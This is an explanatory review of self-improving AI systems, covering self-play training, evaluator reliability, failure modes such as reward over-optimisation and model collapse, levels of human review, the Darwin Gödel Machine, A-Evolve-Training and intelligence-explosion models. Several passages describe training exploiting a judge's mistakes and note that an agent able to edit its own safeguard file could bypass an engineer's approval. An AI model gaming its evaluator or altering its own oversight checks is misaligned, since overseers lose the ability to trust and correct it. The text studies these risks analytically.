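STaR needs questions with answers, and the self-rewarding model needs a supply of requests. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) removes both requirements by having one model write tasks and solve them.

1. As proposer, the model writes a coding task. It may ask for the output of a program, for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits a set of examples.
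2. The system runs the code to check that the task is valid.
3. As solver, the same model attempts the task, and running the code shows whether it succeeded.
4. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks that are difficult but solvable.
5. The updated model takes both roles again.

The proposer's reward is meant to keep tasks difficult but achievable for the solver, which has no success to learn from if it never completes a task and nothing more to learn if it always does. The proposer also learns, unlike the Self-Challenging Agent's challenger, whose weights stayed fixed.

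R-Zero, another 2025 system, starts with two copies of a base model, which Gao and colleagues call a challenger and a solver. They develop together, and the challenger learns to pose problems that the solver can barely solve. "Zero data" in these systems means that people supply no tasks or answers for this stage of training. But the base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and in Absolute Zero the programming language provides an objective check.

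### Ordering evaluators by reliability

Chen, Wang and Qu arrange evaluators in a "verification hierarchy", with the most reliable at the top. Evaluators lower down are easier to fool but can handle a wider range of tasks.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker, type system | Applies only to tasks that people can state formally |
| Execution feedback | Test suite, compiler, benchmark | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
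| Learned judge | Reward model, language model used as a grader | Can be no better than the judge, and training can exploit its mistakes |
| The model's own assessment | Confidence, agreement among its answers | Cheapest, and easiest to satisfy without being right |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a theorem-proving system can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Learned judges offer no such guarantee. According to research the survey cites, they agree with people about 80% of the time but tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers like their own. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that when training pursues a learned reward too hard, the real quality of the answers rises to a peak and then falls.

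The table's categories are hard to apply to some systems. Self-Rewarding Language Models uses a learned judge, but that judge is also the model being trained. An answer key like STaR's is closest to execution feedback, since it reliably checks the final answer but does not check the reasoning.

The reliability of execution feedback also depends on where the tests come from. CoSPlay, a 2026 system in Chen's survey, has a model write both a program and its tests, so the two can share the same mistake. If the model misread the instructions and applied a discount to orders over £50 instead of £100 in both, every test would pass. The result would show little more than that the program matched the model's own reading of the instructions.

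### Whether improvement follows the ordering

Chen, Wang and Qu claim that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this hierarchy. They present this as a qualitative pattern in the papers they surveyed, not a measured law.

Several results support using automatic checks as the signal. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems with some of the strongest results in the survey, both score candidate programs automatically. Self-play works best where a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving. The self-rewarding model, which grades its own answers, improved at answering general requests but not at mathematics, where those grades are a poor substitute for an automatic check.

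These comparisons can't separate the evaluator's effect from the task's. Proof checkers and test suites exist mostly for mathematics and code, where attempts take few resources, researchers can run many rounds, and models may already be more capable. Any of these factors might explain FunSearch's results. A proper test would give the same model the same tasks and computing budget and change only the evaluator. The survey cites no experiment that does this across all four levels.

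Some results also don't fit the pattern. In 2026, Jianzhe Lin trained models to write code using a reward that a program could verify. The share of problems solved on the first try rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier weights did not prevent the collapse. The reward was sound, so the fault lay in the training process. A signal that ranks high in the ordering may therefore make improvement possible without making it stable.

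At the other end, some methods improve a model without any outside check. Self-Verified Distillation has a model generate and check its own solutions to questions that come without answers, then trains it on the solutions that pass. This improved its performance in mathematics, science and coding. A simpler method fine-tunes a model on its own sampled code without checking it, and still improves its coding.

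One explanation is that such training makes a model use its existing abilities more consistently, much as Yuan and colleagues concluded about their self-rewarding model. If so, weak signals would give real gains that soon run out, while strong signals could support longer improvement. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Chen, Wang and Qu do not settle where the gains without a verifier end.

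The ordering is most useful for judging how much checking a result needs. A reported gain needs a separate test if the model grades its own work, while a proof that a checker has accepted needs much less scrutiny. The ordering is much less useful for predicting how much a system will improve.

### Correcting mistakes without outside feedback

The best-known evidence about the bottom of the ordering is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 conference paper by Jie Huang and colleagues. By Chen's account, they found that models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking a model to reconsider could make its answers worse. If a model cannot identify its wrong answers, it may change correct ones when asked to reconsider.

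This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who cite Self-Refine as evidence that even the strongest models of its day could improve through self-criticism alone. A 2026 study of literary translation suggests that both could be right, because self-criticism may improve how an answer reads without making it more correct. The study tested nine models on seven language pairs and found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

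Other 2026 work also narrows Huang's finding. Elroy Stav and colleagues found that unaided correction still helps somewhat when a model can recheck explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a list of items to include, but helps less with open-ended reasoning. Johannes Zenn and Jonas Geiping identified when the probability a model assigns to an answer indicates whether the answer is correct. ThinkTwice trains a model to solve problems and to refine its solutions, using the same right-or-wrong reward for both. This is compatible with Huang's result because the model learns self-correction with outside feedback.

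The 2025 Mirror Loop study had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round made the answers start changing again. The study measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved, and a model that had found the right answer should also stop changing it. The result is therefore weaker evidence for Chen, Wang and Qu's thesis than they suggest when they treat it as close to a direct demonstration.

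Most new systems in Chen's survey base their revisions on something outside the model, such as a test result or a retrieved document. According to the survey, this shift made the systems less autonomous but more reliable.

### How improvement loops fail

Chen, Wang and Qu describe four ways in which a loop can go wrong. The most direct is that it confirms its own errors. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer seven times. If majority vote sets the reward, training makes that answer more probable, and the model may then give it nine times out of ten. Agreement has risen, which looks like progress, but the model is only repeating its error more consistently. Chuyi Tan and colleagues found this pattern in self-rewarding training, where rewards tied to confidence favoured the mistakes the model was most sure about.

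The problem also occurs without voting. Some models that learn from images come to give more consistent answers while relying too little on the image. In on-policy self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, the model can pick up the copy's shorter, more direct style instead of its better reasoning. Ren and colleagues recommend using a different model as the evaluator, keeping some human-labelled examples as a fixed reference, and treating disagreement between evaluators as a sign of uncertainty.

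Model collapse occurs when models train repeatedly on text that earlier models generated. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses an unusual construction, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of 1,000 of its texts still has about a 37% chance of containing no example. A model trained only on a sample without the construction would have no example to learn from, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of degeneration in *Nature* in 2024. In 2026, Hector Zenil argued mathematically that degeneration is inevitable if the share of information from outside the training loop shrinks towards zero.

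Real systems rarely meet that condition. Ren and colleagues cite research showing that collapse can be avoided by adding generated text to the original human data instead of replacing it. STaR also restarts from the original weights and keeps checking against known answers. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that loops with no outside input degrade, but that the minimum needed to prevent this is unknown.

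Loss of diversity affects the tasks as well as the answers. In self-play, the proposer may find a narrow type of problem that reliably earns its reward and write little else. The solver then masters that type and stops learning anything new. Sophia Xiao Pu and colleagues found that self-play normally collapses unless the system both controls which data enter training and ties the reward to something real. R-Few, a variant that Gao and colleagues describe, gives the challenger a small set of human examples to keep its problems varied and on topic.

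The remaining failure is an outdated objective. A coding agent might keep getting better at passing tests for a version of a product that customers no longer use. Its evaluator would be accurate, its data varied and its training stable, so nothing the loop measures would reveal the problem. Chen, Wang and Qu call this "frame lock-in" and point out that detecting it requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own.

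The survey's evidence for it is weaker than for the other three. The survey cites repeated training campaigns in which a model's behaviour improved but the system learned nothing about how to run the next campaign. It also cites research agents that worked faster with records of earlier failures, though the records sometimes kept them from trying a different approach. Both are real limitations, but neither directly shows an agent pursuing an outdated goal. The survey proposes a benchmark of deliberately outdated objectives, which it says does not exist yet, that would score a system on whether it notices that an objective is outdated, not on how well it optimises for it.

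### Evaluators that improve alongside the agent

Even a good evaluator can become useless if it stays fixed. Once an agent passes every test in a suite, the tests can't show whether its next version is better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) argues that earlier self-improving agents wrongly assume that one standard stays valid as they improve. Its system evolves agents and evaluators together. Self-Trained Verification, from the same year, trains the evaluator itself, because with a weak one, revisions stall when its scores rise but accuracy doesn't, and training fails when it lets bad examples through.

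Chen, Wang and Qu count at least five independent methods from 2026 in which the evaluator changes as the agent does, and they call this approach the field's emerging answer to unreliable evaluation. CoSPlay fits the description because it develops programs and tests together, using each to find faults in the other. But the count is generous, because it includes two methods that don't require the evaluator to change with the agent, though both may produce better evaluators. One breaks a judge's overall grade into yes-or-no questions, and the other works out what a particular judge can assess before using its scores.

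One objection is that the new evaluator needs evaluating too. If an agent's score rises after both it and its evaluator have changed, the agent may be better or the evaluator may have become more lenient. Adding another judge to assess the evaluator raises the same question about that judge. Chen, Wang and Qu accept this objection, and say the most important open question in this line of work is whether a self-trained verifier avoids the circularity or just shifts it elsewhere.

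Their most encouraging example is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. Partway through, its scores kept reaching record highs on an internal measure but stayed flat on an external one. The system detected the mismatch and began treating a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

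The system corrected a misleading evaluator on its own, which most of the loops in the survey cannot do. It could detect the problem only because it had an external result to compare with, and without one the record-high scores would have looked like progress.

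## Identifying who approves a change and whether the improving procedure changes too

During the A-Evolve-Training campaign, nobody approved the system's changes for several weeks. A record of what changed, when, and which signal drove it would look almost the same if an engineer had approved every step. Surveys from 2026 therefore also classify systems by who decides whether a change stays and whether the system ever revises the procedure that produces its changes.

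### Three degrees of loop closure

Chen, Wang and Qu describe human review by the degree of loop closure, which has three levels.

- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change, as in AI-assisted coding.
- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal, such as a test result, drives the changes. People audit the outcomes and decide whether to deploy the new version.
- Closed loop: the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review.

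Suppose a coding agent writes the note "start the database before testing". With a human in the loop, an engineer reads the note before the scaffold saves it, and may remember that some projects start their own database. With a human on the loop, the scaffold saves the note because the tests passed. The engineer sees only that the agent's success rate rose this month, and releases the new version to customers. In a closed loop, the agent keeps the note and continues working for customers without anyone checking the note or the success rate.

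Combining these levels with the survey's four categories of what improves gives a grid of twelve cells. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers belong in the human-on-the-loop cells, and closed loops are rare in every category. The cell that Chen, Wang and Qu consider most consequential covers closed-loop systems that rewrite their own evaluator and so could change what counts as "better" without human review.

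Many systems fall in the middle level partly because it is so broad. An audit can mean reading hundreds of edits or glancing at one average. Researchers also nearly always look at their results before anyone uses the system, so a published experiment will usually count as human-on-the-loop unless they deliberately kept people out.

The survey also applies the levels loosely. It describes the shift from self-criticism to revision based on outside evidence as a move from closed-loop to human-on-the-loop methods, but replacing a model's opinion with a test suite changes the feedback without involving a person.

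For a real system, it is more informative to record who can reject a change, what that person sees, and whether the change takes effect before or after the review. One system may need several entries, for instance if it saves memories automatically but an engineer must approve new weights. Designers can also make review easier by restricting what may change. SHARP, a financial trading agent in the survey, revises only a structured set of written rules, which people can read, compare with the previous version and roll back. Its designers argue that in a noisy market, an agent free to rewrite its whole prompt can't tell a flaw in its logic from bad luck.

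The location of the approval step also matters. Chen, Wang and Qu cite research arguing that safeguards belong outside an agent's running program, because an agent with enough access to that program could modify any safeguard inside it. If the coding agent can edit the file that tells it to ask an engineer before saving a note, the engineer's approval depends on the agent leaving that file alone.

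### When the reviewers change too

*Agentic Evolution*, by Microsoft's Sico Team, covers human involvement under selective pressure, the last of its three axes. Roughly, the first axis, evolutionary substrate, is the part that changes; the second, consolidation pathway, is how an improvement becomes a lasting part of the system; and selective pressure is whatever determines which improvements are kept.

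The team looked at the first two axes together across the roughly 300 papers and found that failures in consolidation depend on the pathway, not on the part that changes. The choice of pathway depends on whether the changed material comes in separate pieces, as saved notes do, whether its results can be verified, and what infrastructure the developers can use.

*Agentic Evolution*, which Microsoft posted on 3 July 2026, classifies selective pressure as either autonomous or human-involved. The team writes that, as far as it knows, earlier surveys omitted this distinction or included it within another category. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, dated the same month, addresses human review directly.

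Microsoft's two categories are coarser than Chen's three levels, but they account for people who influence a system without approving its changes. Suppose a customer-service agent keeps whichever style of reply its customers rate highest. It is human-involved in Microsoft's scheme because the ratings determine which style it keeps, but it could be a closed loop on Chen's axis if nobody reviews the changes.

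According to the Sico Team, autonomous selection works best where there is a deterministic check independent of the system, which is consistent with the ranking of evaluators by reliability. Without such a check, returns diminish and repeated rounds can make the system worse. The team concludes that reliable improvement then depends on human judgement, which is scarce and slow to obtain. Current systems also treat this judgement as constant.

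The team tested that assumption against nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics. The studies offer converging evidence that using AI in its default, unstructured form can reduce people's ability to evaluate work independently, often without their noticing. The effect is not universal and depends on the task and the design of the interaction.

An engineer who approves an agent's edits with the help of AI summaries may, after a year, be worse at spotting a bad edit on her own. The system would still count as human-in-the-loop, and she would still review 100% of the edits. This example extrapolates from findings about students and workers in general, which may not hold for engineers whose job is to find faults. A team could test for the effect by occasionally mixing known bad edits into the queue, removing the summaries, and counting how many of the bad edits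 the engineer rejects.

The Sico Team concludes that human input is endogenous, meaning that the process people guide also shapes their input. The team proposes monitoring the abilities of both the agents and their human partners for as long as a system is in use. An economics study that Chen, Wang and Qu cite suggests that the design of the review also matters. It found that reliability depended less on the model's capability than on how people and the model divided the work, including whether people committed to a judgement beforehand.

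### Zong's three stages

The second question is whether the improvement procedure itself changes. An agent may collect better notes while always following the same rule for writing them. Liu and colleagues, as summarised by Chen, Wang and Qu, argue that this is the main weakness of current systems, in which engineers hard-code the improvement procedure and only the thing it improves can change.

Zong and colleagues write the whole system at time t as Sᵗ = (Aᵗ, Eᵗ), where A is the group of agents, including how they divide the work, and E is their environment. The record of what has happened so far is τᵗ. An evolution mechanism Ω turns each version of the system into the next:

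Sᵗ⁺¹ = Ω(Sᵗ, τᵗ)

(Gao's definition uses Ω for the set of possible observations and Γ for an agent's architecture. Both letters mean something else here.)

The survey's three stages differ in which of these parts can change. In agent–agent co-evolution, the agents adapt to one another in a fixed environment:

Aᵗ⁺¹ = Ω(Aᵗ, E, τᵗ)

WaltzRL trains one agent to hold conversations and another to criticise its replies. The critic earns a reward only when its suggestions improve the next reply.

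In agent–environment co-evolution, the environment changes as well:

(Aᵗ⁺¹, Eᵗ⁺¹) = Ω(Aᵗ, Eᵗ, τᵗ)

In COvolve, a language model writes code for both the levels of a simulated world and the controllers that act in them. An agent that writes tasks for another agent also counts as part of the environment, because the two agents work on different tasks. R-Zero therefore belongs at this stage, even though its challenger and solver began as copies of the same model.

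In meta co-evolution, Ω itself changes, through a revision process Γ that the system generates:

Ωᵗ⁺¹ = Γᵗ(Sᵗ, Ωᵗ, τᵗ)

Sᵗ⁺¹ = Ωᵗ⁺¹(Sᵗ, τᵗ)

The system revises its mechanism first, then uses the revised mechanism to update everything else. Suppose an agent's rule is to save a lesson after every failure, and several lessons have turned out to be wrong. Γ might change the rule so that the agent waits for three similar failures before saving a lesson. The agent then uses the new rule to decide whether to save today's lesson. If the order were reversed, the agent would save today's lesson under the old rule before the new one took effect.

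Ω covers five decisions: what to change, when, how, where, and how to judge the result. A system could revise some of these and leave the others fixed. The superscript on Γ allows a different revision process at each step, but no equation describes where the next one comes from. Any program people build has to start with some procedure they wrote.

Zong and colleagues see gains from the two earlier stages shrinking as existing systems approach a plateau, and they hope meta co-evolution will overcome this limit. They have little direct evidence that it will, and acknowledge that only limited work meets their definition. Their full ideal of open-ended evolution also requires the system's adaptive capability to grow without limit, which no finite experiment could confirm.

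Few systems qualify, partly because the definition requires at least two co-evolving parts beneath the changing mechanism. Promptbreeder revises its own mutation-prompts, but Zong and colleagues call it a precursor because it evolves a single entity. They say the same of Gödel Agent and *Hyperagents* (2026), which both revise the machinery an agent uses to modify itself, and of SIA, which uses feedback to choose between changing its scaffold and changing its weights. They place only the Red Queen Gödel Machine beyond the precursors, because the joint results of its evolving agents and evaluators guide a meta-agent.

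*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving optimisation algorithms, instead describes Gödel Agent and *Hyperagents* as fully open-ended. One can avoid this dispute over labels by listing which parts of the improving procedure a system can change: the component that writes modifications, the rule that decides which versions to build on, the evaluator, or the instructions for revising any of these.

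### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system modifies its code, then measures how well the new version does on coding tasks.

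The run starts with one simple coding agent. It has a language model whose weights never change, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each iteration produces one new agent.

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature that might help.
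3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and implements it in a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and continues to 50 more if the agent can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200 tasks.
5. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

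The last step lets the search recover from bad results. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best agent's lower score on the full benchmark is a common result of picking the top scorer among many candidates on a small test, where luck helps some of them, so the full-benchmark figures are the better estimate.

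Zhang and colleagues compared the complete system with two variants on each benchmark, and it outperformed both. In the first variant, the original agent wrote every modification, like the fixed meta agent in ADAS. Scores improved in the early iterations, but the gains quickly tapered off. In the second, the agents could modify themselves, but the program kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad modification made later progress harder.

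The comparison with a fixed modifier is more relevant to whether a changing procedure helps. It suggests that better coding agents also write better modifications, which the whole design assumes. Whether the benefit compounds is a separate question. The assumption is plausible but not certain, because repairing someone else's program and deciding what an agent needs are different skills.

The improvements also carried over to other models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

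Gao and colleagues use a nine-column table to show what each method changes. They mark the Darwin Gödel Machine in only two columns, prompt and single-agent architecture, and leave all three tool columns blank. But the system rewrote its edit tool, which originally could only show or replace a whole file, so that it could show selected lines and replace specific pieces of text. The system also changed its workflow so that the agent makes several attempts at a task and a model call picks the best. Comparing the code before and after the run would therefore show changes to both tools and architecture.

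Another table in the same survey correctly lists the updated parts as a codebase of "tools, workflows, prompts". The columns may be blank because the edit tool was treated as part of the agent's code, since Gao and colleagues note that the distinction between agent and tools blurs when an agent can rewrite itself. However, the first table lists AlphaEvolve as creating and mastering tools, although that system mainly searches for algorithms that other software will use. A blank in the first table is therefore weak evidence that a part stayed the same.

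### A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon to automate post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. The researchers entered the system in a public competition where everyone started from the same 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. The model had to solve logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule, such as how a string of bits changes, and applying it.

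People first prepared a workspace with the base model, the code that builds the training data, and the training and evaluation code. The system then ran the same cycle four times.

1. The system makes eight copies of the original workspace and assigns a coding agent to each. One agent trains with the standard recipe to measure random variation. Each of the other seven explores a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data.
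2. The agents edit the recipe or data, launch training on graphics processors, fix errors, evaluate the resulting models and report what happened. They remember nothing from earlier rounds.
3. A collector agent combines the eight reports and retrieves the scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A meta agent rewrites the search policy, a document that guides the next round. It contains the best settings so far, the directions to explore and a growing list of ideas that are not worth more computing time.

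The meta agent works under a "constitution" that it can read but not edit. Every round starts from the original workspace, so a successful recipe is passed on through the search policy and never through a partly trained model. Shi and colleagues first tried a team of specialised agents, for data, training and evaluation, that built on each other's unfinished work. They believe this design failed because unnoticed variations accumulated as work passed between agents, until it was impossible to tell which change had helped.

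| Round | Approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjust basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine the early gains and measure random variation | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Look for changes that should also help on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness. Their internal score on these puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the system later gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that equation puzzles were not limiting the model's performance. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score while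 raising the leaderboard score.

The system's final score was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry as of 1 June 2026. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score "held-out", but the system retrieved it every round and used it to choose what to try next. The score is therefore not an independent test of the finished model, though human competitors could also adjust their work to the leaderboard. The campaign ran only once, with one base model and one benchmark. The last gain was only 0.01, so the evidence that the new search policy caused it is weak.

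Shi and colleagues also used the system to train Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. They had no human results to compare with, so these runs show only that the process can finish at that scale.

### What people still fixed

No one intervened between workspace setup and the final submission, but people had chosen the competition, the base model, the evaluation code, the number of agents and the rules for revising the search policy.

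Shi and colleagues regard the change of strategy in round 4 as their most important result, because the system revised what counted as evidence. But under the constitution, the meta agent already had to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and use the gap between the two scores as a calibration signal, so people had anticipated that the internal score might mislead. The meta agent itself worked out where the score was misleading and designed a round of experiments around that conclusion, which is still more than most systems in the surveys do.

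The table classifies both systems on the questions so far. The entries are inferences from the published designs.

| Question | Darwin Gödel Machine | A-Evolve-Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Scaffold: prompts, tools and control code | Scaffold: the search policy and the record of findings |
| What triggers the change? | The start of a new iteration, between rounds of testing | The end of a round |
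| How long does it last? | Indefinitely, in the archive | Until the meta agent rewrites the policy; dead ends stay on the list |
| What signal drives it? | Results on coding tasks | An internal test and a public leaderboard |
| Who approves each change? | A program | The meta agent |
| When are people involved? | They set up and monitor the run, and control any later use | Before the first round and after the last |
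| What changes in the improving procedure? | The agent that writes the modifications | The policy that decides what to try |
| What stays fixed? | Model weights, benchmarks, archive and selection rule | Base model, original workspace, evaluation and constitution |

The trained Nemotron model is the system's product, so its weights are left out of the answer to "What changes?" The published design doesn't describe the model taking over the work of the agents that trained it. Listing its weights as the update target would wrongly imply that the system had retrained itself. Chen, Wang and Qu avoid this problem by placing the system in their category for automated research.

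Both systems meet Gao's conditions for self-evolution because they learn from their own results, keep what they learn and propose their own changes. The stricter definition by Zhou, Hu and colleagues also requires an improvement under an equal budget. This is harder to show for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent that makes several attempts at each task may do better only because it uses more computation.

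On Chen's axis, the Darwin Gödel Machine is probably human-on-the-loop. A program admits new agents to the archive, but the researchers monitored the changes, ran everything in an isolated environment with time limits, and did not use the resulting agents for real software development. They also warn that selecting only for a benchmark score can introduce unwanted behaviour that the benchmark does not measure. A-Evolve-Training was a closed loop during its campaign. Chen, Wang and Qu call it the closest published system to one that develops AI models without people, but note that people specified its objective and limited its search. Their axis does not capture this human role because it covers who checks a change against the objective, not who chose the objective.

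Neither system reaches Zong's meta co-evolution. A-Evolve-Training follows the order of the equations, because the meta agent revises the search policy before the next round uses it. But the agents that do the training start each round without memories and the competition stays the same, so no two parts adapt to each other. The Darwin Gödel Machine's population of agents changes, but its benchmarks and rules for selecting parents are fixed.

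Zhang and colleagues treat the fixed selection process as a limitation and hope that later versions can modify it. Shi and colleagues instead credit their frozen workspace and constitution with making the system work, because a result from round 4 can be compared with one from round 1 only if both started from the same place.

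## Translating the categories into the language of the intelligence explosion

The Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training both went through several rounds of improvement without a person approving each one. An older debate is about whether a process like this could keep speeding up until AI far surpassed people. Its participants care less about which part of a system changes than about whether each improvement brings the next one sooner, and they have their own terms for this.

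### Good's argument and the return on reinvestment

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

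The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long it would take to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale, the successor designs one that scores 5 points higher still, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of these gains as the main open question. He calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gets by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, where physicists tracked k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky uses k to sort the positions people take, without claiming that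 minds behave like uranium.

- k below 1, a "fizzle": most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. If ability grows with the logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work give 6 units of ability. Reinvesting those 6 along with the original million again gives almost exactly 6.
- k slightly above 1, a "combustion": the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people reinvesting what they learn. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, because any one system would contribute only a small part of the total.
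- k well above 1, an "explosion": people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth might be much faster than anything in human history.

The reactor also shows why the length of each cycle matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without that delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

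The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI doubles the effort but the remaining improvements are three times as hard to find, progress slows to two-thirds of its earlier rate. Bostrom also describes a crossover point, after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. The crossover depends on who does the work, while the surveys' closed loop depends on who reviews the changes. An AI that did 99% of the design work would be past the crossover, but the loop would still be open if an engineer approved every change.

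Recalcitrance is hard to infer from past progress. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers computer chips, whose cost fell exponentially while production grew exponentially. The steady fall in cost could mean that chips stayed equally easy to improve, or it could reflect the growing effort that went into them.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and scaffolds of later AI. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps make more of them. The loops have different delays because developers can try a better algorithm on existing computers, while a better chip must first be manufactured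 and greater production may need new factories.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines whether the software loop could be explosive on its own. It considers an AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI software, and it assumes that the number and quality of chips stay constant. Chips would probably keep improving in reality, but this assumption isolates the effect of software.

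Their definition of software includes new architectures, better training data, learning algorithms, prompting and scaffolds. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The first AI able to do all the research might need so much computation for each useful thought that its copies would do the work of far fewer people. Later software improvements would reduce the computation needed, so the same chips could support more research.

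### When the software loop accelerates

A simple version of the model has two quantities. S is the level of AI software, and R is all the research done on it so far. In suitable units:

S = Rʳ

dR/dt = cS

In the first equation, software doubles r times each time cumulative research doubles. In the second, the rate of research is proportional to the level of software, because AI now does the research. The constant c sets the initial pace.

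For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile research runs twice as fast, because S has doubled. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, each one takes longer than the last. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

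| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Speed of research, relative to the previous doubling | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |

Research gets harder in every column, including the one that accelerates. An explosion therefore requires only that the difficulty grow more slowly than the research workforce, not that improvements become easier to find.

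With r = 2, the equations produce infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. No real system could do that, so r would have to fall at some point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this by lowering r a little with each doubling until software reaches a ceiling. It also accounts for many researchers working at once duplicating some of each other's work. This duplication helps determine r, and for a given r, more of it makes the doubling times change more gradually.

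Forethought estimates that r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, the simple model shortens a 12-month doubling only to 10.7 months for the next doubling and 9.5 for the one after. Forethought puts the chance that software would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20%. Much of that gain comes from an initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, before any further acceleration.

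The paper warns that its inputs involve a lot of guesswork. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also criticizes the data and models behind such estimates. It finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends experiments to measure the returns.

### Matching the two vocabularies

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each survey category. The matches are approximate because the surveys classify methods, while the model describes the progress of AI software as a whole.

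| Survey category | Nearest term in the explosion debate | What the category does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Change to weights, prompts, memory, tools or architecture | A rise in S, if the change helps AI research | How much research the rise required |
| Change during a task | Effort spent on one problem; no lasting rise in S if the system discards the change | What carries over to later research |
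| Change between tasks | A lasting rise in S, if the change helps AI research | Whether the next rise comes sooner |
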